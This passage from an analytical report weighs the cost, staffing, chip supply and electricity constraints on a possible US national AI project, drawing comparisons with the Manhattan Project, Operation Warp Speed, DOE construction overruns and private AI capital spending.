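These are DOE's most notorious projects, but several others are in trouble. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that nine of NNSA's 16 major projects under construction have exceeded their budgets by at least 20% or will by the time they finish. The combined overrun rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, according to GAO. Most of it probably comes from the Uranium Processing Facility.

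DOE does much better with smaller and more familiar jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) lists six cleanup projects that DOE had completed since 2022, five of them early and under budget. All five cost less than $250 million, and two added storage units of a kind the Savannah River Site had built before. Even at the Uranium Processing Facility, the contractor finished site preparation and the electrical substation for less than estimated.

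A data centre is more like the substation than the MOX plant, and DOE regularly buys large computers. Its Frontier supercomputer cost about $600 million and opened at Oak Ridge in 2022, close to schedule. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, was years late, mainly because Intel delivered the chips late. But Frontier uses only about 20 to 30 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus would be a much bigger purchase than any that DOE has managed.

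### Overruns in wartime

The Manhattan Project also went far over budget, so it would be unfair to compare these projects with it as if it had not. K-25's construction alone cost roughly four and a half times the $100 million that Roosevelt had approved. The whole project cost $1.89 billion, nearly five times the $400 million that Groves and his colleagues had forecast to Roosevelt in December 1942.

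Y-12 exceeded its first cost estimate by a slightly larger multiple than MOX ever did. Extracts from Groves's memoirs in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) give a first construction estimate of $12–17 million and an actual cost of $304 million by the end of 1946, about 18 times the top of that range. Groves explained that the first estimate was for a much smaller plant, but modern project managers often give the same explanation. He had also expected to need 2,500 workers and ended up with more than 24,000.

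The wartime government was no better at predicting costs than later agencies, but it was much faster. This speed protected the project, because the plants were nearly ready by the time anyone could see what they would cost. K-25 began production about 26 months after Roosevelt approved it. The MOX project ran under four presidents, long enough for DOE to find a cheaper way to dispose of the plutonium.

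Parallel designs also helped the Manhattan Project. When K-25's builders could not get a working barrier, Groves still had Y-12 and Hanford, so the delay did not threaten the whole programme. NNSA originally planned to dispose of its plutonium in two ways, by making some into reactor fuel and sealing the rest in glass or ceramic. It dropped the second method in 2002 to save money, and after that, problems at the MOX fuel plant affected the whole effort.

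Finally, Groves could make a decision and move on. At the Uranium Processing Facility, the contractor warned of large cost increases in July 2022. NNSA then analysed the causes and drew up 20 corrective actions, a separate DOE office reviewed its work, and the deputy energy secretary approved a new budget in December 2024. Construction continued in the meantime, but resetting the budget took 29 months, three months longer than K-25 took from approval to production. Groves would not have waited for these reviews, though they were worthwhile. NNSA discovered that MOX was in trouble through similar reviews, which DOE introduced in 2010.

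Some of the Manhattan Project's speed came from leaving problems for others to fix later. Building 9212 does not meet modern safety codes for earthquakes and high winds, and NNSA expects to spend about $463 million to keep it running until 2035. Hanford's tanks contain waste from both the Second World War and the Cold War. DOE estimates that cleaning up all its sites will cost more than $500 billion. Most of the contamination dates from the Cold War, but the Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion cost does not include any of the cleanup.

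A data centre leaves no radioactive waste, so a federal AI project could probably go faster without doing similar harm. It would still have less room for error on cost. If a $41 billion campus cost five times its estimate, the extra $164 billion would be about three times DOE's annual budget. An overrun that large is unlikely, because most of the money would go on commercial machines with known prices.

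### Operation Warp Speed

The best recent example of a fast federal project is Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020 and appointed Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccines at the drug company GSK, and Gustave Perna, an Army general who specialised in supply, to lead it. Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, but regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on 11 December, and Moderna's a week later.

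The programme's budget had reached about $18 billion by October 2020, almost exactly the latest estimate for the Hanford waste plant.

Slaoui and Perna used several of Groves's methods. They backed six vaccines of three different types, with two companies working on each type, so that one failure would not end the programme. The companies began production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, which saved time but meant the government would lose money if a trial failed. By the end of February 2021, regulators had authorised three of the six vaccines.

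The government also promised to buy vaccines in advance. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer took no federal money for development, so it might have succeeded without Warp Speed, though the guaranteed sale made it less risky to expand production. Moderna depended much more on the government, which paid nearly $1 billion towards development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses.

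Officials put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction to expand vaccine factories. Perna's staff planned the deliveries, but private firms carried most of the doses.

Production and delivery, the parts of the vaccine program most like an infrastructure project, caused more problems than the science. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. In early 2021, workers at a federally supported factory in Baltimore contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses.

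### Copying Warp Speed for power plants and chip factories

Advance purchases would probably help most with power equipment. Gas turbine makers lost a lot of money when a boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they have been wary of building too many new factories. A federal promise to buy turbines for ten years might persuade them to expand. The same promise would do less for AI chips, where the government would mostly be paying to move ahead of other buyers.

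The government could also copy the condition in Pfizer's contract and pay a power company only if it delivered electricity by a certain date. The company would then have a strong reason to hurry, and officials would not need to understand every detail of the design. But it would have to borrow far more to build a power station than Pfizer spent on its vaccine, so it would want a high price for that risk.

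Backing several designs makes sense for new kinds of reactor, since any one design might fail, but it would be expensive. At Vogtle's cost of $16 billion per gigawatt, building six one-gigawatt reactors of different designs would cost nearly $100 billion, more than five times Warp Speed's budget. The government could afford six sets of drawings and a few prototypes, but that would take longer. In chip manufacturing, the government would have very few options, because only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make anything close to the most advanced chips.

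Army logistics would carry over poorly from vaccine delivery to AI infrastructure. Drivers can deliver vaccine to any town with a road and a freezer, but a power station can't supply a data center campus without a transmission line between them.

Priority orders would work much as they did for vaccines, except that a gigawatt campus needs a far larger share of the country's transformers and turbines. Filling its orders first would delay deliveries to hospitals, factories and ordinary power companies, which would object.

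The biggest difference is that Warp Speed built very little from scratch and mostly paid companies to convert or extend existing factories. For power plants and chip factories, construction is the slow part, and a guaranteed buyer does not speed up the physical work.

The rebuilding of New Orleans's flood defences is a better precedent for construction. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave the Corps of Engineers about $14.5 billion, most of it up front, and the Corps got permission to shorten the usual environmental reviews. It had the main levees, gates and barriers ready for a once-in-a-century storm by the 2011 hurricane season. The Corps built the largest barrier while engineers were still finishing the design, the approach that GAO had advised against at Hanford. The risky approach may have succeeded because a surge barrier uses much more familiar technology than a nuclear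 waste plant.

The Corps also gave DOE more realistic estimates for all three of the troubled nuclear plants. It challenged NNSA's 2010 figure for the Uranium Processing Facility, helped produce the $17.2 billion estimate for MOX, and warned in 2018 that finishing the Hanford plant could cost $33–42 billion. The Corps has had its own failures, such as the Olmsted dam on the Ohio River, which Congress authorised in 1988 at $775 million and which opened thirty years later at a cost of about $3 billion. Even so, the Corps would be at least as good a choice as DOE if a president wanted a federal agency to supervise the construction of AI campuses.

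### The pace of the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, is the government's largest recent attempt to get factories built. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, partly to reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan, and created a 25% tax credit for building and equipping them.

Commerce was slow to award the CHIPS Act grants. It had to set up a new office, write the rules and negotiate with each company. It invited the first applications in February 2023 and announced its first preliminary award that December, $35 million for a defence contractor. TSMC signed a final agreement for $6.6 billion on 15 November 2024, 27 months after the act became law. That was slightly longer than the K-25 uranium plant took from approval to production. Intel, Samsung and Micron signed over the next few weeks. Congress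 exempted many of the projects from federal environmental review only in October 2024.

TSMC began building its Arizona factory before the CHIPS Act passed, and the factory was close to volume production when the company signed its grant agreement. The grant therefore did not pay for the start of the project, although TSMC probably expected a subsidy when it chose Arizona. TSMC said a shortage of workers who could install the equipment accounted for part of the construction time. Intel had planned to open its first Ohio factory in 2025, but by early 2025 it had delayed the opening to 2030 or 2031 because it was short of money and customers.

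Still, companies started building before they received the grants. The Treasury Department calculated in 2023 that spending on building electronics factories had almost quadrupled since the start of 2022. The tax credit probably caused much of this increase, because any company that met the conditions could claim it without negotiating. But some of the projects were under way before the law passed, so it is hard to say how much the law added to the spending.

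A government short of skilled officials has good reason to prefer subsidies like the tax credit, which are quick and require little judgement. A state-directed project needs officials who can choose a site, reject a bad design and notice when a contractor's figures are wrong. The Commerce Department already had trouble finding such people to manage $39 billion, slightly less than the price of one gigawatt campus.

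### DOE after the staff cuts

DOE has lost many of these people since January 2025. Its workforce shrank by about a quarter in 2025, according to GAO's *DOE Workforce* (30 November 2026). More than 3,000 employees took the Trump administration's offer to resign after a period of paid leave, and about a third of them had jobs DOE considered critical, such as engineers and physical scientists. Almost any employee could accept the offer, so DOE had little control over which skills it lost.

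| Part of DOE | Change in federal staff | Work it oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole department | Down about 25% in 2025 | – |
| NNSA | Down 12%, to about 1,755, by early 2026 | $25bn annual budget; 70,000 contractor staff |
| Cleanup office | Down 33% from 2023 to 2025, to 856 | More than $500bn of remaining cleanup |
| Hanford cleanup staff | Down 37% (96 people) | Includes the waste treatment plant |
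| Clean energy demonstrations | Down 85% by June 2025, to about 40 | About 100 projects worth $27bn |

NNSA lost staff just as its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. The agency has also cut back its oversight of nuclear material security, Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. The cleanup office was already short of people in 2024, when GAO blamed understaffing for delays, overruns and accidents. It lost 14 nuclear engineers in 2025 and now has only 19, and more than half of its nuclear engineering posts are empty, according to the staffing study in GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). The staff who left Hanford included 29 engineers and scientists, some of whom directed projects, according to Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear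 site lost 37% of fed staff*.

DOE also lost many of the people who award and manage its funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*, a July 2026 analysis with the EFI Foundation, an energy think tank, found that DOE had lost 47% of its grants managers and 42% of its loan specialists. Across the whole department, excluding NNSA, the employees who had left had a combined total of nearly 30,000 years of government service.

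DOE can still spend money quickly. In the first three months of 2026, its science and energy innovation offices announced as many awards as in all of 2025, worth four times as much. New activity then fell sharply in the second quarter, and the Federation of American Scientists suspects the staff shortage caused the drop. Announcing an award takes much less work than supervising it for years. MOX shows that problems from weak supervision can take a long time to appear, so the worst effects of the cuts may not be visible yet.

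Hiring has picked up only a little. DOE hired 193 people from January to May 2026, more than in the last eleven months of 2025, but even more people left. Contractors can fill some of the gaps, and the national laboratories, staffed mostly by contractor employees, have deep expertise in supercomputers. But only federal employees may award a grant or commit the government's money.

A federal AI project might not need many supervisors. NNSA's MOX office became much better at spotting its contractor's problems once it had 36 people, half of them contract staff. Even ten campuses might need only a few hundred good supervisors. The government could find that many if it paid well and hired quickly, but it would be competing for them with the companies building the private campuses.

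## What a wartime share of national income would buy in chips

A federal project would have to compete with private companies for chips as well as for supervisors. Estimates of what a determined government could spend usually start from the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its most expensive year, about 0.4%. The same share in 2026 would be roughly $130 billion. Companies in the United States already spend more than that on AI infrastructure, so federal spending at that level would buy a lot of computing but would not transform the market for it.

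### The bomb and Moon programmes as shares of GDP

The 0.4% figure comes from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, which also puts the bomb project's peak at 1% of federal spending. The report gives 1946 as the peak year, which is odd because the big plants were already running by the summer of 1945. Its percentages fit 1944 or 1945 better. If 1% of federal spending was 0.4% of GDP, the government was spending about 40% of GDP, as it did in those years but not in 1946.

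Sources disagree about Apollo. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% of GDP for its peak in 1966, while Berg and Ho, who estimated the possible size of an AI Manhattan Project for Epoch AI, use 0.8%. The lower figure covers the Moon programme alone and the higher one covers all of NASA. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending at its peak. NASA as a whole took 4.4%, or $5.9 billion, according to the personal finance site lovemoney (2022), so its share of the economy was about twice Apollo's. (The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's funding that year at only $4.5 billion, probably because it leaves out some staff and building costs.)

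The Manhattan Project and Apollo both spent much less in an average year than at their peaks. Chessen and Martell write that each took about 0.4% of GDP annually, but Apollo averaged $1.4 billion a year, against a peak of $3 billion, and cost $19.4 billion over 14 years. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion in total, less than 1% of a single wartime year's GDP.

American GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, judging by *How Much Is $646 Billion?* from the investment firm Apollo. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $130 billion a year, and NASA's about $260 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, those sums would buy roughly three and six one-gigawatt campuses a year, respectively.

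### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho asked how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model. They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of 2025 GDP that NASA received at its peak.

They measured chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s by comparing how many calculations per second each can do on paper. The calculation runs as follows:

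1. Three years at $244 billion comes to $732 billion. Berg and Ho set aside a fifth for other costs, which leaves about $586 billion for hardware.
2. In the first year, a dollar buys 22 billion calculations per second. They assume that this improves by 30% a year. Over three years the money buys the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.
3. The project trains with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the price in step 2 but let the chips work twice as fast.
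4. The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.
5. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's American sales forward and assumed that the government pooled most of the chips. They estimated that this would give it about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That total looks too high, because at the same 40% efficiency and 8-bit precision, 27 million chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, is close to this, so the discrepancy matters little.

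Over three years, the budget totals 2.4% of one year's GDP, nearly three times the share that the entire Manhattan Project took. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, the same budget-based calculation gives about 9 million H100-equivalents and 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### How the assumptions have held up

Chips have become cheaper faster than Berg and Ho expected. Their figures imply a price of about $45,000 per H100-equivalent in the first year, falling to $27,000 in the third. Van Nieuwerburgh's gigawatt campus contains about 420,000 GPUs and $28 billion of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100s each. If the campus uses these chips, the price is already about $27,000 per H100-equivalent.

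However, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, less than the four-fifths they assumed, so the two errors nearly cancel out. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $732 billion would buy about 19 million H100-equivalents and the campuses to house them.

The technical assumptions look reasonable. Epoch AI believes major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers. Meta reported 38–43% efficiency when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, although it used 16-bit numbers and at most 16,000 chips. Keeping millions of chips equally busy would be harder.

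The forecast of 27 million chips was probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That suggests about 11.5 million H100-equivalents were running there at the end of 2025.

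Li notes in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew as fast in 2026, the United States would have about 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, a year before Berg and Ho's date and without a national project. Part of the difference is that Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, while the later figures also include chips from Google and several other companies.

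Training runs have grown much more slowly than the supply of chips. The largest run that Our World in Data lists, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Berg and Ho's run would be more than 200 times larger. The record has slightly more than doubled since they wrote, although about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no published estimate.

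The strongest models do not always need the largest runs, either. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its models this year mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply points out that this does not rule out the most powerful ones having used more.

A shortage of chips does not explain why the runs are so small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 100 days would be enough for that many chips to complete a run about 12 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between serving customers and research. In 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments and only a minority for final training runs.

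A government could put everything into one enormous run, but it would still need some of those experiments. Berg and Ho point out that engineers usually scale up through a series of trial runs, which take time however many chips they have. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

No single campus could do the training run soon, either. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to be able to do 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Using 8-bit numbers, a campus of that capacity could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly a sixth of Berg and Ho's figure. Microsoft's completion date has since moved into 2028. A national project would have to link several campuses or build a much larger one, and Berg and Ho thought it could find enough electricity for the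 larger campus.

### What companies already spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald calculates from their results. That is about 60% more than the government would spend in a year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts annual capital spending by the largest cloud and AI companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 1.4% of GDP.

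These totals overstate American AI spending because they are whole-company budgets. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment, for instance, was outside its cloud division. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, measured only companies' spending on AI data centres, computers and networking equipment inside the United States. That spending was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

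Juniewicz took figures for data centre construction from official statistics and counted only computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI investment. This method could include some ordinary office computers, or miss some AI machines because companies may have cut other purchases to pay for AI.

Goldman Sachs expects a larger total for all of 2026, just under $600 billion in the United States. AskFuzz, an AI news site, puts the bank's figure at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. The bank's total is probably larger partly because of timing, since the four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent over 50% more in the third quarter than in the first. Goldman Sachs also appears to count more kinds of investment.

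| Spending | Share of US GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $130bn |
| Apollo programme alone, 1966 | 0.4% | $130bn |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.8% | $260bn |
| AI infrastructure in the US, early 2026 (Juniewicz) | 0.8% | $260bn |
| Large technology companies, all investment worldwide, 2025 (Slok) | 1.4% | $450bn |
| AI investment in the US, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | 1.8% | $581bn |
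| Large technology companies, all investment worldwide, 2026 (Vanguard) | 2.4% | $777bn |

Even by the lowest estimate, private AI spending takes up twice the share of national income that the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Slok reports that analysts expect the large companies' investment to be about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. That would be more than double the telecoms boom's peak in 2000, but less than half the housing boom's peak in 2005.

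### What federal money would add

An extra $130 billion a year in government spending would raise American AI investment by at most about 22% over Goldman Sachs's figure. Computing capacity would probably rise by less, because a buyer of that size would push up prices. Berg and Ho's estimate leaves out this effect.

Supply already appears to be holding companies back. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. If a federal project started in 2027, other buyers would already have reserved much of what it needed.

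The money would go further if the government concentrated it on one developer. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's spending had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A project with $130 billion a year could outspend both together. It would also own its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

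Pooling existing chips would be quicker than buying new ones. The five leading American developers in Epoch AI's data together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so a merger would have given one project about three and a half times OpenAI's compute. If the government had commandeered every AI chip running in the country, the project would have had six to seven times OpenAI's compute. Berg and Ho estimated a four- to fivefold gain and thought consolidation alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

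The government would have to negotiate with only a few owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Customers would be the harder problem. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, and a project that took all of OpenAI's chips would cut them off.

So at present a state-directed project would mainly add consolidation and priority. Federal money would matter much more if private investment faltered, and the companies have less spare cash than they did. Over the past year, the cash that Fitzgerald's four companies had left after capital spending fell by 70%, to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they brought in during the third quarter.

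### Logic, memory and packaging

Money cannot quickly expand the supply of chips. A leading AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data. A factory has to join these parts on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Ordinary packaging cannot provide enough short, fast connections between logic and memory, as Epoch AI explains.

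Asian factories dominate the production of advanced logic, packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic. The leading AI chips also depend on TSMC's packaging process. Most of the memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. The third big supplier, Micron, is American but makes much of its memory in Asia.

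In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory for their AI chips, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, laptops and other products took most of the rest of the logic. If TSMC agreed, a government could therefore get far more logic by delaying phone production. But almost all the packaging and memory it took would come from other AI projects.

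Suppliers have expanded quickly without federal orders. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory may since have become the tighter constraint. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though designers also put more memory in each chip, which would also raise its share.

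Even a buyer with top priority would have to wait, because TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipping. An emergency order placed in early January would produce its first chips in late April, if the memory was available. Growth beyond what existing factories can supply would take years, because new ones would have to be built.

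Like gas turbine makers, memory companies have been through slumps that give them reason to worry about overbuilding. A long-term federal purchase guarantee might reassure them and bring some of the new factories to the United States.

### American factories and a Taiwan crisis

TSMC designed its first Arizona factory to make 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers a year. The four AI chip designers needed only about 400,000 of those in 2025, so the Arizona factory, at full capacity and with no other customers, could have met more than half of their demand for logic wafers.

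The weak point is turning those wafers into finished chips. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but TSMC still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on an Arizona plant the same month and planned to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix was planning a memory packaging plant in Indiana for 2028, and Micron expected its new Idaho factory to start producing memory in 2027.

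If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan before the packaging plants opened, TSMC's Arizona fabs would be making logic dies that hardly anyone could package into AI chips. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Samsung can make logic and memory and package them together in South Korea. But designers would have to adapt their chips to a different process, which would probably take many months, and neither company could replace TSMC's volume soon.

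The United States would keep the chips it already had, which would work for several more years, but its stock would stop growing. At the recent pace of growth, a country that received no new chips for a year would end the year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Every developer would compete for the same fixed stock, and a government could enlarge its own project only by taking machines from somebody else. The crisis might hurt China more, since Epoch AI research described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that China is more exposed to disruption of the chip supply chain.

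### A Chinese campus for comparison

China has much of what American pessimists envy, including plentiful electricity and what Dan Wang calls an engineering state. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make way for data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's campus there has four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, and three appear to be operating.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. Horinger is still one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

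They blame American export controls, which restrict the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and less than a third of that of Nvidia's B200. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of compute will be roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. American companies, by contrast, can get the best chips but often struggle to find enough electricity to run them.

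## Where the electricity would come from

The Manhattan Project needed a great deal of electricity, though far less than people often think. Kenneth Nichols, the Army colonel in charge of the Manhattan Engineer District, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Gosling's official history repeated the figure, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still gives it.

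In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked Nichols's claim against wartime records. Oak Ridge's consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month, an average of 269 megawatts. That was only about 0.9% of the roughly 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours the whole country generated in a typical month. Reed suspects Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplied the site. Oak Ridge's lines could carry up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of TVA's capacity at the end of the war.

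The United States now generates roughly 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 500 GW. Oak Ridge's wartime share of that would be about 4.4 GW. Spending the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for three years would buy roughly a 10 GW AI campus. At full capacity, the campus would take 2% of today's generation, a little over twice Oak Ridge's share. At 60–80% of capacity, which is typical for data centres, it would take 1.2–1.6%. If Nichols had been right, the modern equivalent of Oak Ridge would be more than 70 GW, and powering a 10 GW campus would seem easy by wartime standards.

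Groves could also put his factories where there would soon be power, because his supplier, TVA, was adding capacity. It grew from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942, when planning for Oak Ridge was beginning, to 2,507 megawatts in August 1945. That increase was more than three times what Oak Ridge's lines could carry.

### Testing Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho argue that electricity would not hold back a national project much. They calculate that their 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. The calculation has three steps:

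1. A server with eight H100 chips has a maximum rating of 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. With a tenth added for cooling and other overheads, 27 million chips would need about 38 GW.
2. Chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and the project would buy many of its chips in the later years. This roughly halves the total, to 18.5 GW.
3. Berg and Ho multiply by a "utilization" of 0.4, which gives 7.4 GW.

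The third step looks like a mistake. Utilisation here is the 40% of theoretical speed that Berg and Ho expect chips to reach in training, but chips also use power while they wait for data, fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports how much power an eight-chip H100 server used while training an image classifier and a language model. The server drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rated maximum, with the chips almost fully busy. If the same ratio held for the national project, it would draw about 15 GW, twice Berg and Ho's figure.

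That figure comes from one server and two fairly small models, and average power would be somewhat below the peak. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) found that demand varies with the kind of model and how engineers set up the training, so no single ratio will be exact. Epoch AI's own rule that data centres use 60–80% of their capacity would give 11–15 GW.

Low utilisation may therefore save some power, but far less than 60%. The supply also has to cover peak demand, so 18.5 GW is a better estimate of what the government would have to build. Even that may be too low. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a one-gigawatt campus holds about 420,000 GPUs. If each is worth 2.5 H100s, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 26 GW, though newer chips should reduce this.

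Berg and Ho compared their 7.4 GW with the 8.8 GW of new gas plants that developers planned to install in 2027, but those plants would supply less than half of the corrected 18.5 GW. They also suggested enlarging a planned campus at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, by requisitioning power from nearby plants. They estimated that this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and thought locals would barely notice. At 18.5 GW the shares rise to about 10% and 29%, and the loss would certainly be noticeable in Pennsylvania.

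Berg and Ho deliberately tested the hardest case, with every chip at one site. The chips that companies already run have electricity, so a government that linked existing campuses would need few new power plants. It would need more if it added chips or concentrated them. A Manhattan-sized budget would buy a smaller project, with about 9 million H100-equivalents, that would need 6–9 GW.

### The wait for gas turbines

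A federal campus that could not get enough power from the grid would probably burn gas on site, as the developers of AI campuses at the former uranium plants in Portsmouth and Paducah plan to. Three companies make most of the large turbines. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, gives their positions in August:

- GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract, including reserved places in the queue, and had sold more than half of its 2031 production.
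- Siemens Energy had orders for 69 GW and a waiting time of about three years.
- Mitsubishi had orders for 32–35 GW.

The queue has lengthened since. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's results. It also expects its average price per kilowatt to rise almost 50% this year from 2025. A project that spent $41 billion on each gigawatt campus could afford the higher price, so the delay would be a bigger problem than the cost.

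The government might save several years by going to the front of the queue for turbines. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together shipped 9 GW of turbines in one quarter, so a 10 GW campus would need little more than three months of their output, plus some spare units in case of breakdowns. But until the factories expand, every turbine the government got would otherwise have gone to another buyer. Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's turbine customers are data centre operators, so many of the buyers who lost out would be electricity companies. Siemens Energy's chief executive says data centre orders have already led other buyers to put off decisions. An American priority order also wouldn't directly bind factories in Germany or Japan.

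A federal commitment to buy turbines could increase the number built, rather than only redirect them from other buyers, though not soon. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual capacity from 20 GW to 30 GW in 2030, but an analyst quoted by Jaffe thinks it will do so only if orders become firm. The company was not yet ready to discuss 2032. A federal guarantee to buy turbines from 2032 onward might persuade the company to expand, but it would not help a campus due to open in 2029.

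Even without federal help, the manufacturers may also be getting over their fear of overbuilding, so a federal guarantee would change less now than it would have in 2023. Siemens Energy now thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

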